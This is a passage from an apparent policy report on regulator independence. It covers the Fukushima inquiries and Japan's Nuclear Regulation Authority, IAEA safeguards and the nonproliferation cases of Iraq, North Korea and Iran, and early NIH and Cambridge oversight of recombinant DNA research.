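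Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed a commission of ten outside experts to investigate the Fukushima accident, the first of its kind in the country's constitutional history. The commission held more than 900 hours of hearings and interviews with 1,167 people, and reported its findings in *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012).

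The commission found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. They also knew a wave higher than the official estimate could disable the seawater pumps and damage the reactor cores. NISA knew TEPCO had done nothing about either danger, but it made no rule and gave no specific instructions. It also kept no records of its discussions with TEPCO about tsunami defences, so outsiders could not find out about the problem.

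NISA handled earthquakes in much the same way. After Japan updated its earthquake guidelines in 2006, NISA asked companies to check their existing plants against them, but left any strengthening work to the companies. TEPCO was supposed to finish its checks by June 2009, but privately moved the date to January 2016. When the earthquake struck, it had made none of the necessary reinforcements to reactors 1, 2 and 3.

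The most damaging evidence was that NISA had told the companies they did not need to prepare for a complete loss of power because it was unlikely, and had then asked them to write the justification for its decision. The commission obtained proof only by using its legal right to demand documents, after NISA had failed to answer several requests.

The commission called this regulatory capture. It said the power companies' lobbying association resisted new rules because they might interrupt reactor operations or help people suing the companies. In 2010, when regulators began to favour compulsory measures against severe accidents, the association lobbied them to slow down.

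This evidence comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof than anything known about the NRC. It shows what public safety required, that regulators knew it, and that the industry worked to prevent it. But NISA had its own reasons to avoid new rules, because it had assured the public for years that the plants were safe and a strict new rule would have suggested otherwise. The commission also found that TEPCO often deferred to METI and left it to take responsibility. The ministry and the companies wanted the same thing, so it is difficult to tell which was leading the other.

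### Why the inquiries disagreed

Three other inquiries examined the accident. *Lessons From Fukushima* (2013) compared all four and found that each organiser distrusted the others and expected their results to be biased.

| Inquiry | People interviewed | Access to evidence | Account of the regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament's commission | 1,167 | Legal power to obtain documents; most hearings public | Captured by the companies and protective of themselves |
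| Cabinet's committee | 772 | No power to compel anyone; private interviews | Short of staff and skills, with outdated guides |
| Private foundation's commission | Over 300 | TEPCO's top executives refused to take part | Fewer resources than the companies, unclear duties and too few specialists |
| TEPCO's own committee | About 600 | Company records and employees | Approved TEPCO's precautions and failed to pass on a US safety measure |

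The cabinet's inquiry, the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, reached milder conclusions than the parliamentary commission. Its *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) said NISA had not sufficiently fulfilled its role, and recommended more staff, better training and regular updates to the agency's safety guides. The committee blamed a "myth of safety", the belief in government and industry that a severe accident could not happen in Japan. *Lessons From Fukushima* notes that the committee did not explain where this myth came from or discuss the close ties between regulators and companies. Even so, the committee recommended separating the regulator from bodies that promoted nuclear power.

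A lack of expertise and a lack of independence could both have contributed to NISA's failure. The private commission pointed out that Japanese ministries moved officials to new posts every two or three years, so few became specialists, and regulators who know less than a company tend to rely on it. But ignorance cannot explain why NISA did nothing about a tsunami risk it had discussed with TEPCO for five years. The parliamentary commission's explanation, a lack of independence, is stronger on this point, partly because the commission could obtain documents that the cabinet's committee could only request.

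TEPCO's committee claimed that nobody could have anticipated such a large tsunami. But the private commission found that in 2006 a TEPCO department had presented a simulation of an unexpectedly large tsunami, and that senior managers had dismissed the simulation as "academic". After public criticism, TEPCO largely abandoned its defence in late 2012 and early 2013.

### National culture

In a message at the front of the English version, the parliamentary commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, instead traced the accident to national habits such as obedience and reluctance to question authority. He called it a disaster "Made in Japan" and wrote that other Japanese people in the same jobs might well have done the same.

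This cultural explanation fits poorly with his commission's own conclusion that the root causes lay in "the organizational and regulatory systems", which parliament can change. Gerald Curtis, an American political scientist who studies Japan, objected at the time that blaming culture excused the people who had made the decisions.

Similar failures outside Japan also count against Kurokawa's view. In the United States, the AEC hid the results of its cooling tests, and NRC staff let Davis-Besse keep running. Soviet designers ignored a known fault in their control rods. Nearly all of these people worked for organisations that stood to lose from admitting the danger.

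The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake's epicentre than Fukushima Daiichi, but it shut down safely. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it on higher ground. The comparison is not conclusive, because the parliamentary commission said that Onagawa and another plant avoided an accident partly through luck. But it shows that Japanese engineers made different decisions about tsunamis.

Culture may still explain why people inside a badly designed system seldom objected to it, and why habits can survive when a government replaces the system.

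### The limits of accident inquiries

Each inquiry worked backwards from a disaster. Investigators who do this easily find the warning that came true but seldom count the warnings that officials were right to set aside. Even allowing for this, NISA's record on tsunamis looks bad, because the agency knew how a tsunami could cause such an accident and knew that TEPCO was unprepared.

A more serious limit is that nobody holds an inquiry into a dependent regulator whose plants have never had a major accident. If 20 countries kept their regulators inside energy ministries and two had disasters, investigators in those two would blame the arrangement and nobody would examine the other 18. A reactor at Three Mile Island also melted down four years after Congress separated the NRC from the nuclear programme. Chernobyl and Fukushima therefore show how dependence can cause harm, but not how much it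 raises the chance of an accident.

### The Nuclear Regulation Authority

The parliamentary commission wanted a new regulator that would be independent of the operators, of the bodies promoting nuclear power and of politics. In September 2012 Japan abolished NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). The prime minister appoints its five members with parliament's consent. The NRA is attached to the Ministry of the Environment but makes its own rules.

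The *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, by the Japanese think tank Asia Pacific Initiative, reports that the old system left companies to decide how to bring existing plants up to new standards. The NRA can now order them to do so, and can stop a reactor or cancel its licence if they refuse. Parliament also removed the promotion of nuclear power from the law on reactor safety and limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension of up to 20 years. Staff who transfer to the NRA from METI are not supposed to go back.

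The NRA has used these powers against large companies. In 2020 Kyushu Electric had to shut its two Sendai reactors because it missed a deadline for building backup facilities against terrorist attacks. In 2021 the NRA barred TEPCO from operating its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant after security failures there, and lifted the ban in December 2023.

The NRA's firmest decision concerned the Tsuruga 2 reactor. Japanese rules forbid companies to put important reactor buildings above a fault that may move. Japan Atomic Power, the owner, could not rule out that a fault under the reactor was active, and in 2020 the NRA discovered that the company had rewritten descriptions of rock samples in its application. In November 2024 the NRA refused permission to restart the reactor. This was its first refusal under the post-Fukushima standards, and NISA had never made a comparable decision. The company said it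 would do more surveys and apply again.

### Too strict or too weak?

Power companies, business groups and many politicians in the governing party have complained that the NRA is too slow. Hokkaido Electric applied in July 2013 to restart its Tomari 3 reactor and waited 12 years for the NRA's approval. By January 2026, 15 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident had restarted.

Delay can also cause deaths. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi argued in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019) that Japan's reactor shutdown raised electricity prices, which led people to heat their homes less, and that more people died from the cold than from the accident itself. Their estimates cover the years just after the accident, when nearly all reactors were closed, so they include deaths from the shutdown as a whole and don't separate out those caused by the NRA's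 reviews.

The NRA is responsible for only part of the delay. It approved the safety plans for Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's reactor 6 in 2017, but TEPCO did not restart the reactor until January 2026. Fixing TEPCO's security failures and winning the local governor's consent took much of that time. At the Tomari plant, the operator took years to show that a nearby fault was inactive.

Critics on the other side say the NRA accepts companies' estimates too readily. In January 2020 the Hiroshima High Court stopped the Ikata 3 reactor because it found the assessment of a nearby fault and volcano inadequate. The same court lifted the order in March 2021, ultimately siding with the NRA. Asia Pacific Initiative says Japan learned a great deal from the accident, but finds that unclear responsibility and a highly bureaucratic culture have survived from the old system.

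### Reactors older than 60 years

A 2023 law tested the NRA's political independence. The government wanted more electricity from existing reactors, so it proposed that time spent shut down for safety reviews or court orders no longer count towards the 60-year limit. A reactor that had stood idle for 12 years could then run until it was 72. The law also gave METI's minister the power to decide how long a reactor may operate. The NRA would check each ageing reactor at least every ten years and could still refuse to let it continue.

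The NRA approved its part of the plan in February 2023 by four votes to one. Akira Ishiwatari, the geologist who voted against it, said that no new scientific finding justified the change and that it did not make reactors safer. Another member voted in favour but complained that an outside deadline had rushed the discussion. Before the public debate began, NRA staff had discussed the plan privately with METI officials several times. By then, former METI officials held the NRA's three most senior staff posts.

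The NRA argued in its defence that how long a reactor may run is a question of energy policy, while its own job is to decide whether the reactor is safe. This is a reasonable distinction, since a well-maintained reactor does not become dangerous as soon as it turns 60. But a fixed limit is easy to enforce, and the new system depends on the NRA being willing to close an old reactor when METI wants it to run. The rules took full effect in June 2025. No Japanese reactor has yet reached 60, so the NRA has not had to make that decision.

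### False earthquake data at Hamaoka

The Hamaoka plant shows that a regulator can be independent and still be deceived. The plant lies in the area where scientists expect a huge earthquake along the Nankai Trough, and its owner, Chubu Electric, shut it in 2011 at the government's request. To restart reactors 3 and 4, Chubu had to estimate the strongest shaking they might face. It proposed 1,200 gal, about 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity, and the NRA accepted the figure as reasonable in September 2023.

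Chubu told the NRA that it had calculated 20 sets of earthquake waves and chosen the one closest to the average. Outside lawyers later found that employees had first picked the wave they wanted, then selected 19 others to make it look average, as Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) explains. Suppose honest calculations would average 1,400 gal. An employee who prefers 1,100 could keep running calculations until 19 other results fall evenly around that figure, then present it as typical. Each of the 20 calculations could be correct, so a reviewer who checked only those 20 would find nothing wrong.

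The lawyers confirmed improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. Employees had felt pressure from senior management to manipulate the data, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026).

In the inspection model's terms, the NRA was willing to act but lacked knowledge. It began to investigate only after an informant contacted it in 2025. Its response was still very different from the government's treatment of Sugaoka 25 years earlier. Chubu admitted the problem in January 2026, and in September it announced that its president and chairman would resign and that it would withdraw its restart application. The false figures never put anyone in danger because the reactors had stayed shut throughout, though the reactors might already have been running if the NRA had worked as fast as its critics wanted.

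Chubu submitted an improvement plan in late November, as *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026) reports. On December 9 the NRA provisionally put the violation in the most serious of its four categories, according to Xinhua's *日本监管部门将滨冈核电站数据造假定为最严重级别* (2026). The NRA will not review a restart until further inspections satisfy it that Chubu can correct its own failings.

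## Can international nuclear inspectors be independent of states?

Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority can order a company to shut down a reactor, and the Japanese state will enforce the order. International inspectors have no state to enforce their decisions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which some people want to copy for AI, can inspect a country only if its government has agreed to inspections. Governments also fund the agency and sit on its board. In 1946, eleven years before the IAEA opened, five American advisers predicted that this kind of inspection would fail and proposed a much more powerful body.

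### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, asked five advisers how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, chaired the group. The others were J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the design of the atomic bomb, and three business executives.

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded unanimously that a treaty in which countries renounced the bomb and inspectors checked compliance would not work. Most people who had thought about the problem wanted such a treaty. Peaceful and military programmes use the same mines, enrichment plants and reactors for most of the steps towards a bomb. A reactor that made plutonium would be legal under the treaty, so inspectors would have to find out what its owner meant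 to do with the plutonium.

They also argued that inspectors who only policed others would know too little. An inspector cannot search for a factory that works on a principle he has never heard of, and an agency with no research of its own would soon fall behind the people trying to evade it. One large enrichment plant might also need 300 inspectors, who would have to check individual workers as well as instruments. Good scientists would not want the job, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". The host country would take every awkward question as a sign that outsiders doubted its honesty, and countries that suspected each other would have a reason to start secret programmes.

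Barnard and colleagues therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. Only the Authority could mine uranium, enrich it, make plutonium or study atomic explosives. Countries and companies could get licences for safer work, such as running small research reactors and power reactors with "denatured" fuel, altered to make it hard to use in a bomb.

Owning the plants would keep the Authority's staff at the forefront of nuclear technology and make cheating much easier to recognise. If anyone else opened a uranium mine, that would be a violation, and nobody would need to prove what the uranium was for. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that none would gain a large advantage by seizing those on its own soil.

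In terms of the inspection model, the plan traded independence from the programme for knowledge. The Authority would have had a dual mandate like that of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which Lilienthal began to lead later that year. Barnard and colleagues thought development work would attract able people. But if the Authority had judged the safety of its own reactors, it would have had the same conflict of interest as the AEC, on a world scale.

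The line between safe and dangerous activities was also less secure than it looked. The State Department's press release *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) shows that doubts about denatured fuel led officials to convene bomb scientists within weeks. In 1962 the United States exploded a bomb made with the kind of plutonium that power reactors produce. Barnard and colleagues had warned that the line would move, which was one reason they wanted an Authority with its own scientists.

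### Why the plan failed

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added fixed penalties for violations and said that no country should be able to veto them. According to F. G. Gosling's history *The Manhattan Project*, the original report had deliberately avoided both subjects. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains that the United States would give up its bombs only once the Authority could ensure that nobody else could build one. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first.

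In December 1946 a UN commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

A gentler plan would probably have failed too. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, points out that in August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. His foreign minister added inspections to the Soviet proposal in November 1946, after the Americans attacked it for leaving out international control. Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for Moscow, said forty years later that "Stalin would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". Barnard and colleagues had expected national rivalry to defeat inspectors, and it also stopped governments from accepting the alternative.

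### The compromise of 1957

President Dwight Eisenhower revived the idea of an international agency in 1953, and the IAEA began work in 1957. Its founders kept the dual mandate but left states in control of nearly all the mines and plants. Under its statute, the IAEA must "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. It must also ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its help for military purposes.

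The dual mandate causes less trouble at the IAEA than it did at the AEC, because the IAEA has no large reactor programme of its own to protect. Its help with medicine, farming and power also gives poorer countries a reason to belong. Still, the IAEA encourages countries to adopt a technology whose misuse it must then detect.

The agency depends on its members in other ways. Its Board of Governors has 35 member states, including those with the most advanced nuclear technology. The Board appoints the Director General for four years, with the approval of the full membership, and can give the Director General orders. Members fund the agency and must approve its budget by a two-thirds majority. The statute forbids staff to take instructions from any government, but member governments still choose the agency's head, which is like letting US utilities choose the head of the NRC. The main protection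 is that rival governments sit on the Board, so no single government can easily control it.

### How safeguards work

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Each government declares its material and facilities to the IAEA and reports later changes. Inspectors visit the declared sites, where they measure samples, count fuel and check the agency's seals and cameras. They also compare the records with what they find:

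material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the month with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. It should have 110 kg left, so if inspectors find 107 kg, 3 kg is missing. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb. If a large plant handles 8,000 kg a year and the measurements are uncertain by 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, ten times that amount. Seals and cameras matter because accounting alone could miss the theft of enough plutonium for a bomb.

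Inspectors report any violation they find to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board tells the country to correct the violation and reports it to the Security Council. The agency can stop its own assistance and suspend a member's privileges, but only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind all countries, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

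### Iraq

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre and found none missing. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The agency learned the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in the country.

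The failure only partly matched the prediction of 1946. Nuclear experts knew how Iraq's main enrichment method worked, because it used large electromagnets, as the United States had done during the Second World War. The inspectors missed it because they looked where Iraq had told them to. The IAEA already had the right to request a "special inspection" elsewhere, but had not used it to search for hidden plants.

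Member states responded in 1997 with an extra agreement, the Additional Protocol. A country that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its manufacture of enrichment equipment and its related research. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and test dust for traces of secret work, so they can investigate whether a declaration is complete as well as correct. The protocol is still voluntary, and some countries with substantial nuclear industries, such as Brazil, have long refused to sign it.

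Iraq also provided the best evidence that the agency can defy a powerful member. In March 2003, with the United States about to invade, Director General Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. He was right. The United States, which pays about a quarter of the agency's regular budget, later opposed a third term for him but found too little support and gave up. The agency was more independent of its largest funder than its statute would suggest, although ElBaradei's report did not prevent the war.

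### North Korea

In 1992 North Korea let inspectors in and declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in a tiny amount. The inspectors' samples showed within months that this was false. The inspectors asked to visit two suspected waste sites, which they knew about partly from American satellite pictures, and North Korea refused. The Board reported the case to the Security Council in April 1993. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme for eight years, but North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the NPT the next month and tested a bomb in 2006.

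The inspectors did their job in North Korea, but governments failed to act effectively on what they found. Since 2009 the IAEA has had to monitor the country from outside. *IAEA discovers new uranium enrichment facility in North Korea* describes how the agency identified a second enrichment plant at the Yongbyon site in 2026 by comparing satellite images with photographs that North Korea had released. Satellite images cannot show how much uranium is inside a building. Euronews (2026) reports that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, estimated that the country has a few dozen warheads.

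### Iran

Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. It also stopped following the rule that a state must tell the IAEA about a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the bombing on June 22.

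The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. A new agreement in September allowed inspections to resume, and by November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites, according to the IAEA (2025). Iran cancelled the agreement on November 20, the day the Board demanded a full account of its uranium. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. Since then, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station.

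Before the first attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). That would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235. The agency counts 25 kg of uranium-235 as roughly enough for a bomb, so further enrichment could give Iran material for about ten. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they have not been able to verify it since June 2025. They also do not know exactly where one of Iran's enrichment plants, at Isfahan, is located. They were due to visit it on the day the bombing began.

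In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss renewed monitoring while the US president was threatening further attacks. According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), it also asked the IAEA to keep its information confidential, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. Iran's fear is reasonable, since a list of the places where it now keeps uranium would show an attacker where to strike. But Iran had begun to restrict inspectors four years before the bombing, and the IAEA says that no country can suspend a safeguards agreement. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, reports that on November 19 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors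 out.

Governments disagree about what to do with the inspectors' findings. In November 2025 the Russian Federation (2025) told the Board that nothing in Grossi's latest report called for a resolution. In June 2026 the Board criticised Iran again in the resolution *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), which passed by 21 votes to three with ten abstentions. But the Board had still not sent the Security Council the report that the statute requires after a finding of non-compliance. In September, more than a year after it was due, four Western governments proposed a resolution to send it, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026).

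### Exporters that regulate themselves

In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. They agree on conditions for selling nuclear material and equipment, and each applies them through its own export licences. The group has no inspectors and cannot punish a member.

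The exporters have a commercial reason to cooperate, because common rules stop a rival from winning a sale by imposing fewer conditions. In 1992 they agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to the five recognised nuclear-weapon states and to countries with safeguards on all their nuclear material. This excluded India, which had refused to join the NPT.

In September 2008 the group exempted India from that condition. The United States wanted a strategic partnership with India, and American, French and Russian companies hoped to sell reactors there. The group decides by consensus, so any member could have blocked the exemption. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted but gave way under heavy American pressure, after India repeated its promise not to resume nuclear testing.

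Supporters of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2008 exemption for India argued, correctly, that it brought more of the country's civilian reactors under inspection. Critics replied that India could now import uranium for its power stations and save its own for weapons. China later sold more reactors to Pakistan, which is also outside the NPT, and claimed that an earlier agreement allowed the sales. The group has survived, but its strongest members changed a central rule in 2008 because another goal mattered more to them.

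### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

After Chernobyl, governments also negotiated the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty on reactor safety that took effect in 1996. Article 8 writes the regulator's independence from the nuclear programme into international law by requiring "effective separation" between the regulator and any organisation that promotes or uses nuclear energy.

Japan had already accepted the convention when it put its regulator, NISA, inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The treaty requires regulation and promotion to be separated but does not require them to be in different ministries, so Japan could claim to comply. An IAEA team that visited at Japan's invitation in 2007 judged NISA effectively independent of the ministry's energy agency, although it suggested that the law should make this clearer. The Fukushima accident in 2011 showed that this judgement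 was badly wrong.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety relies on embarrassment to make countries comply. About every three years, each country reports on its own compliance and answers questions from the others, mostly behind closed doors. The convention gives no one the power to inspect a plant or fine a government. Other parties may ask the United States about the White House's influence over the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but they cannot force any change. After the Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed stricter rules on reactor design. The United States and Russia were among the opponents, and in 2015 the parties settled for a declaration with no legal force.

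### Why the system has lasted

The IAEA has lasted for nearly 70 years partly because it asks governments for much less than Baruch did. Governments keep their nuclear plants, and the most powerful keep their weapons and their vetoes. Most countries also want to know that their neighbours are not building a bomb, and they can get that assurance only by accepting inspections themselves. Despite their Cold War rivalry, Washington and Moscow both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Their support made the agency durable, much as European Union law protected the market regulators that Rangoni and Thatcher studied.

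Governments also repaired parts of the system after it failed. India's test led to the suppliers' group, and Iraq's secret programme led to the Additional Protocol. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. Inspectors deserve only some of the credit, because American military protection gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build their own.

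The wars with Iran may make governments less willing to admit inspectors. The United States and Israel bombed sites that inspectors had been visiting for years, while North Korea, which expelled its inspectors and built a bomb, has not been bombed. The comparison is imperfect because North Korea can also threaten Seoul with ordinary artillery. But a government deciding whether to admit inspectors could still conclude that a bomb would protect it better than inspections would.

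## Who oversaw early genetic engineering and gene therapy?

The scientists who invented genetic engineering were the first to propose limits on it, and the agency that funded their research then wrote the rules. By contrast, governments owned nuclear technology before they regulated it. Genetic engineering uses recombinant DNA, which scientists make by cutting DNA from different organisms and joining the pieces. When they put the new molecule into a bacterium, it can multiply along with its host.

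### A pause and a meeting

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He then planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at another laboratory, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed that step. By 1973 other scientists had made it much easier to cut and join DNA.

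In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would use DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to appoint an advisory committee and write guidelines.

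About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow the pause. Berg drew up the final invitation list himself, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Almost everyone on it was a life scientist. A few lawyers spoke, and 16 journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting was over. Science for the People, an activist group, sent an open letter doubting that molecular biologists were "capable of wisely regulating this development alone", but the participants did not formally discuss it.

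On the third evening, lawyers described how courts and government agencies might hold scientists responsible for an accident. This made the scientists more determined to agree on their own rules. Overnight, the organisers wrote a statement that would let most work resume under precautions matched to its risk but require some experiments to wait. Only four or five people voted against it the next day. NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met the day after the vote and adopted the statement as interim rules.

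The participants understood the new technique better than anyone, but many knew little about epidemics. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, asked one panel which of its members had handled organisms that could cause an epidemic. They sheepishly admitted having too little experience.

Donald Fredrickson, who became NIH's director later in 1975, also came to think that the scientists should have consulted more experts on infection, who knew how unlikely the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to start an epidemic. The narrow invitation list therefore probably made the first rules too strict, the opposite of what theories of capture predict.

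### The funder writes the rules

NIH issued its guidelines on June 23, 1976. They ranked experiments by risk and required two kinds of containment. Physical containment had four levels, from simple laboratories for harmless organisms to ones with airlocks and protective clothing. Biological containment meant using bacteria or viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

NIH now funded and promoted the research and also decided how scientists could do it. Erwin Chargaff, a prominent biochemist, considered this an irreconcilable conflict of interest, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Congress had recently broken up the Atomic Energy Commission over a similar conflict. NIH's director, Fredrickson, wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that guidelines would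 serve the public and also protect scientists' opportunity to continue their experiments.

LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the advisory committee, defends the arrangement in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. The committee met in public and published its records, and the director let it work independently. Researchers had a strong reason to obey because NIH could cut off their funding. Walters helped run this system, so his approval is unsurprising, but he also thought there were good arguments for separating oversight from funding in future.

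NIH used its power over grants to punish Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles. In 1980 Cline had tried to treat two patients in Israel and Italy with recombinant DNA without authorisation. An NIH inquiry found that he had broken both the guidelines and federal rules on human research. NIH imposed penalties on his current grants and restricted his access to new ones for three years, which would have had much less effect on a privately funded scientist.

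The NIH guidelines bound scientists who received its grants, and other federal agencies agreed to apply them to research they funded. Private firms without federal money could ignore them. Some, including Genentech and Eli Lilly, voluntarily submitted plans for large-scale production, but firms wanted to keep commercial information secret. The committee therefore had to consider meeting in private, although openness was one of its best answers to the charge that NIH was policing itself.

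### The commission Congress did not create

In 1977 Senator Edward Kennedy proposed taking oversight of genetic engineering away from NIH. Under his bill, an 11-member national commission would set safety standards and license laboratories, and six of its members would not be biologists. The Senate committee argued in its report that NIH's department was the wrong regulator because NIH financed much of the research, according to Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article hostile to the bill, notes that the commission could also have revoked private laboratories' licenses and fined scientists up to $10,000 a day.

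Scientific societies and universities lobbied hard against the bill. Harlyn Halvorson, a Brandeis University biologist who helped lead the campaign, told Fields that it would create an unnecessary bureaucracy and give lay people too much authority. He also said that in four years of experiments, inserting DNA into bacteria had either reduced their ability to cause disease or left it unchanged. Sullivan reported in *Legislative the Laboratories* that several of the scientists who first raised the alarm had by then become convinced that the work was safe.

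Another dispute concerned local rules. Universities wanted a federal law to override any stricter city or state rules, which environmental groups wanted to keep. In a letter to Kennedy, the Stanford University School of Medicine (1977) complained that without a federal override, researchers would have to repeat the safety debate in every town.

Burke Zimmerman, who explained a later bill for a House subcommittee, thought Congress had become stuck on details. In *The Recombinant DNA Act*, Zimmerman (1978) wrote that nearly everyone involved agreed that NIH's safety standards were sound and should apply to private firms. But Congress could not simply extend them to firms, because NIH enforced them through its grant procedures and had no power to inspect a company. The later bill would have given the health secretary that power for two years and set fines of $5,000. Fredrickson endorsed it,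 but Congress passed neither it nor any of the others.

The AEC's critics had succeeded in 1974 partly because they could point to decisions in which promotion had harmed safety. Kennedy could show that NIH had a conflict of interest but not that it had hurt anyone. New research was also making the danger look smaller while Congress debated. Under Peltzman's theory, we would expect politicians to favour the researchers in such quiet conditions.

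### Citizens decide in Cambridge

Congress could not reach an agreement, but Cambridge, Massachusetts, did. Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory there for some of the riskier experiments. On the evening NIH issued its guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci held a public hearing at City Hall. The city council then imposed a three-month ban on the research, later extended to six months, and created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise it.

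The board's members included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a physician, according to Cambridge Day. Like a jury, they heard scientists argue both sides. After 75 hours of testimony, the board unanimously recommended allowing the research under rules "only slightly more stringent" than NIH's, as The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* puts it. The council passed an ordinance by nine votes to none in February 1977.

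The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied to every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, whoever paid for it. It required laboratories to train all their staff, test new organisms for resistance to antibiotics and try to detect whether bacteria had survived in workers' intestines. It banned the most hazardous experiments. A city committee would review every proposal and visit laboratories. The fine for breaking the rules was $200 a day, which would have mattered little to Harvard, but the health commissioner could also impose the more serious penalty of closing the laboratory.

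If NIH lowered the level of containment it had required for an experiment in June 1976, the ordinance also required scientists in Cambridge to get the city committee's approval before using the lower level.

In 1980 Biogen, a Swiss-based firm, announced plans for a site in Cambridge, and the city council revived the citizens' board to study commercial manufacturing, according to McKibben (1980) in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*. The council extended its rules the next year. Councillor Sandra Graham argued that "you cannot leave it up to private industry to regulate themselves", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*.

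Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, nicknamed "Genetown". In *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser partly credit public participation, which they say built trust and gave researchers clear rules. This is plausible, since a company can plan around a strict rule more easily than around the threat of a ban. But Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) would have attracted companies anyway, and Aidinoff and Kaiser do not compare Cambridge with similar cities that had no such rules. It is safer to conclude that strict local regulation did not keep the industry away.

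### Did scientists regulate themselves?

Scientists often cite Asilomar as proof that they can govern dangerous research themselves, and organisers of later summits on embryo editing took it as a model. Aidinoff and Kaiser argue that self-policing was only a small part of a much longer negotiation. Citizens debated the research in Cambridge, Ann Arbor, Princeton, Berkeley, San Diego and elsewhere, and none of these communities simply adopted the scientists' rules. Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), however, argue in *Self-Regulation of Science* that the history of the NIH guidelines shows self-regulation can work.

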